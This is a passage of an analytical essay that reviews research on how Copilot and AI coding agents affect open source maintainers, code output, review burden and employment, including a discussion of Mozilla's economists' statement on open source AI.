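The remarks about inequality in the same interview are Boysel's. He noted that many people expect AI to increase inequality because training large models takes computing power that only a few companies have. But less able workers seem to gain the most from using AI, at least in the short term, and he took the Copilot study as a sign that AI can lower barriers for newcomers. He wanted policymakers to watch who benefits and step in where the benefits are uneven.

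In *Beyond Productivity*, an article for MIT's Initiative on the Digital Economy, LaMontagne quotes Nagle as predicting that cheaper work will leave people with more to do, not more free time. Nagle also worries that people who ask AI instead of a colleague will lose mentors and new ideas, which he calls something "we're going to have to manage as a society".

In the Copilot paper, Hoffmann and his coauthors suggest that AI could relieve overburdened maintainers and flatten hierarchies. As LaMontagne explains the second idea, junior staff would need less training and supervision, and managers who had moved away from hands-on work could return to it.

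### Open source AI

On his website, Hoffmann says he was one of the initial signers of Mozilla's *Statement from Economists on the Importance of Open Source AI*. The statement is undated, but he signed it as a Harvard economist, so it dates from May 2025 at the latest. The Mozilla Foundation, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, brought together the 30 signatories, who include Nagle and Goldfarb.

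The signatories urge governments and companies to promote open source AI rather than restrict it. They expect it to help startups enter the market, put pressure on the largest firms and let nonprofits build tools they could not otherwise afford. They compare it to encryption, which politicians once feared because criminals could use it to communicate in secret. Online commerce turned out to need strong encryption. The signatories argue that the harm has been small compared with the benefits of an open internet.

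They think openness generally helps people make AI products safe, because outsiders can inspect and test them. They report a "vigorous debate" over whether it also helps malicious users, and take no side. They suggest that national security agencies should reduce the risk of misuse in ways that hold back open source AI as little as possible.

The comparison with encryption is weakest on this second concern, because encryption mostly hides what people tell each other, while the worry about open models is what they might help someone do. The signatories conclude that the benefits will come at "very low cost", but they estimate neither the benefits nor the risks. Hoffmann's signature shows that he accepted the general position, but he may not have weighed each point this way himself.

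Hoffmann does not appear to have commented publicly on AI alignment or catastrophic risk.

### Does AI lighten the load on maintainers?

The hope that AI will relieve maintainers comes from one finding in the Copilot study, that project management made up a smaller share of maintainers' activity when they had free access to the tool. Two other studies of Copilot in open source projects suggest the opposite.

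Xu, Medappa and colleagues at Tilburg University in the Netherlands studied the test version of Copilot, which officially supported only five programming languages, among them Python and JavaScript. In *AI-Assisted Programming Decreases the Productivity of Experienced Developers* (2025), they compared projects in those languages with projects in seven others, such as Java and C++, from July 2020 to July 2022. They could not see who used Copilot, so they chose 2,755 projects owned by Microsoft, whose employees were likely to have access.

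After the test version came out, projects in the supported languages added 17.7 percent more lines of code than the others. Their pull requests also needed 2.4 percent more follow-up changes before maintainers accepted them, after allowing for the larger number of pull requests. Core developers, the quarter who had made the most commits beforehand, reviewed 6.5 percent more pull requests and made 19 percent fewer commits. Xu and colleagues conclude that AI helped less experienced people produce more code and left the experts to check and repair it.

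The numbers do not fit that explanation very well. The researchers calculate that the average core developer reviewed about 10 more pull requests a year and made 164 fewer commits. Ten reviews can hardly take as much time as 164 commits, so most of the drop probably has another cause. The difference in reviewing between core developers and the rest is also not statistically significant by the usual standard.

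Some of the drop in commits may have nothing to do with AI. People who were unusually busy one year tend to be less busy the next, and people who were unusually quiet tend to pick up. The results fit this pattern, since the quietest quarter of developers made 43.5 percent more commits, and the change shrank and then turned negative among busier groups. Comparing busy developers with equally busy ones in the other languages would remove the problem, but the paper's main equation uses a single time trend for everybody. The same tendency would not explain the extra reviews, because Xu and colleagues did not pick core developers by how much they reviewed.

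There were also few beginners who could have caused a burden. During the test phase, GitHub gave Copilot mainly to employees of Microsoft and GitHub and to maintainers of popular projects, and the analysis of individuals covers only people who had worked on several Microsoft projects. The extra follow-up changes are better evidence of a burden, because that result does not depend on sorting developers into groups, but the increase of 2.4 percent is small.

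Song, Agarwal and Wen (2024), in *The Impact of Generative AI on Collaborative Open-Source Software Development*, could identify Copilot users more accurately because GitHub gave them its usage records. They compared projects whose developers used Copilot with projects where nobody did, from January 2021 to December 2022. With Copilot, code contributions rose by 5.9 percent, partly because more people contributed and partly because each person contributed more. Contributions took 8 percent longer to get into the project. More people discussed each change, and they said more. Even so, projects merged more code on time than before.

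Song and colleagues found that core developers' contributions grew more than other people's, but Xu and colleagues found that core developers wrote less. Usage records are better evidence than a list of supported languages, so the 19 percent drop looks doubtful as a general result. However, developers in Song's study chose whether to use Copilot, and may have chosen it for projects that were about to get busier anyway. Song's team tried several other methods to guard against this.

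The delays could have grown without more work for maintainers, because pull requests also wait longer when maintainers spend less time reviewing. The Copilot study found that maintainers with free access reviewed fewer pull requests, so the relief that Hoffmann and his coauthors describe may be one cause of the delay. But the longer discussions suggest that extra work caused at least some of it.

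All three results could be true, because the studies make different comparisons. Xu and colleagues compare programming languages, and Song and colleagues compare whole projects, so both can pick up the effects of Copilot on other people's work as well as the user's own. Hoffmann and his coauthors compare individual maintainers just on either side of GitHub's cut-off. The people who send code to these maintainers are equally likely to use AI on both sides, so the comparison doesn't pick up the effect of their AI use.

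The Copilot study can show, at most, that a maintainer with the tool does less management than a similar maintainer without it; maintainers as a group could still have more to do than before. For example, if other people's AI tools added five hours of reviewing a week for every maintainer, and a maintainer's own Copilot saved two, Hoffmann's method would show the two hours saved, although maintainers with Copilot would be working three hours more than before.

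Xu and colleagues mention that curl stopped paying people for reporting security flaws in January 2026, after AI-generated reports had used up reviewers' attention and revealed nothing useful. A tool that helped curl's maintainers write code faster would not have spared them from reading those reports.

### From code completion to agents

The Copilot study covers code completion in the two years from June 2022. A developer using code completion still has to write code to produce more of it. An AI agent can write the code for a whole task and submit a pull request largely on its own, so a developer can get more code by handing over more tasks and then checking the results. With agents, Hoffmann's prediction could therefore be right about the amount of code but wrong about the time people spend coding.

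The best evidence on this is an August 2026 paper by Chen and Stratton. Their data come from Jellyfish, whose software tracks the work of engineering teams, and cover code, task lists and calendars at 718 firms from January 2021 to March 2026. They compared firms that adopted AI early with firms that adopted it later or not at all. They made this comparison separately for assistants, which suggest code or answer questions, and for agents.

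| Change in coding | After adopting assistants | After adopting agents |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code added | +12% | +30% |
| Commits | +9% | +20% |
| Pull requests | +5% | +23% |

The rise in commits is statistically significant for both assistants and agents, but the other two results are significant only for agents. This supports Hoffmann's first prediction, since firms got more code when code became cheaper.

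However, the firms did not clearly finish more work. Chen and Stratton counted the tasks and larger projects that firms completed and found small increases that could be due to chance. For agents, they can rule out a rise of more than 12 percent. They also predicted how long each task would take an engineer, to check whether tasks had become bigger, and found no sign that they had.

For agents, they trace the gap to code review. After firms adopted agents, reviews took longer and drew more comments, and a larger share of the code needed changes. This weakens the hope of relief for reviewers, at least inside firms. It doesn't contradict the Copilot study's result, because the bottleneck appeared with agents and not with the kind of tool Hoffmann studied. But it is a good reason not to apply that result to the tools developers use now.

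Chen and Stratton found no significant effect on employment either. For agents, they can rule out a fall of more than 2.9 percent in a firm's total staff. The estimate for engineers is much less certain and is compatible with a fall of up to 13.8 percent. Hoffmann made no prediction about jobs. Nagle's view that people will end up with more work fits these figures better than a forecast of mass layoffs would.

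Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang found a similar gap between code and finished software. According to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity*, published in September 2026, developers who used AI tools increased their coding activity by up to 180 percent, but started or worked on only 50 percent more projects and made 30 percent more releases. They also published more apps, with no matching rise in downloads or user reviews. The researchers attribute the gap to the steps that people still carry out after the code is written.

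A 30 percent rise in releases is far more than Chen and Stratton's limit of 12 percent for finished work. The two don't quite conflict, because Demirer and his coauthors followed developers who used AI, while Chen and Stratton averaged over everyone in a firm that had adopted it, including people who barely used it. The flat downloads also suggest that a release is easier to produce than a result somebody wants. Both studies support the prediction that people will code more when coding takes less effort, but they also show that this prediction is a poor guide to output.

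Awan (2026), a software engineering researcher at LUT University in Finland, reached a different result on review. She followed 669 developers in 103 projects before and after AI agents began to contribute, and compared them with 228 developers in projects without agents. Reviews became faster, less detailed and more permissive in both groups, so she concludes that agents were not the cause.

This seems to contradict Chen and Stratton, who found slower reviews with more comments. One possible reason is that a firm is accountable to customers for its software, so it may check an agent's code more carefully. Another is that Awan's comparison has the same limitation as Hoffmann's. Developers in projects without agents can still use AI to write or review code. If most of them do, an effect of AI on reviewing would appear in both groups and cancel out.

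Awan also found that developers put about as much effort into coding after agents arrived as before. They tested their code somewhat more, and pull request descriptions grew by 77 percent, possibly because AI wrote some of them. This weakens the idea that AI moves people toward coding, which was the Copilot study's main result. It does not contradict Hoffmann's broader rule, since agents may make testing and writing descriptions easier too. But the rule is hard to refute, because whenever people do more of something, one can usually argue that AI made it easier.

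### Waiting for the electric motor

Hoffmann's comparison with electric motors fits the evidence from 2026. If review delays the work that follows coding, firms will gain little from faster coding until they change how they review. But we would also see small gains today if large ones were never going to come. A fair test would compare firms that reorganized their work around AI with firms that only bought the tools. Chen and Stratton mainly compare firms that adopted AI at different times, so that comparison cannot show whether reorganizing leads to larger gains.

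The gains could also come without much reorganization. MIT Sloan reports that researchers expect better AI to take over some of the steps that now cause delays. If AI could review code as reliably as an experienced maintainer, a firm could release software faster without reorganizing its process. Hoffmann would then have been right that the largest gains were still ahead, though not for the reason he gave.

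The suggestion that AI will flatten hierarchies remains untested. More code and slower reviews could even strengthen hierarchies by making firms depend more on the senior people they trust to approve changes. Chen and Stratton's data include staff records and calendars, so researchers could check whether managers are spending less time in meetings and more on code.
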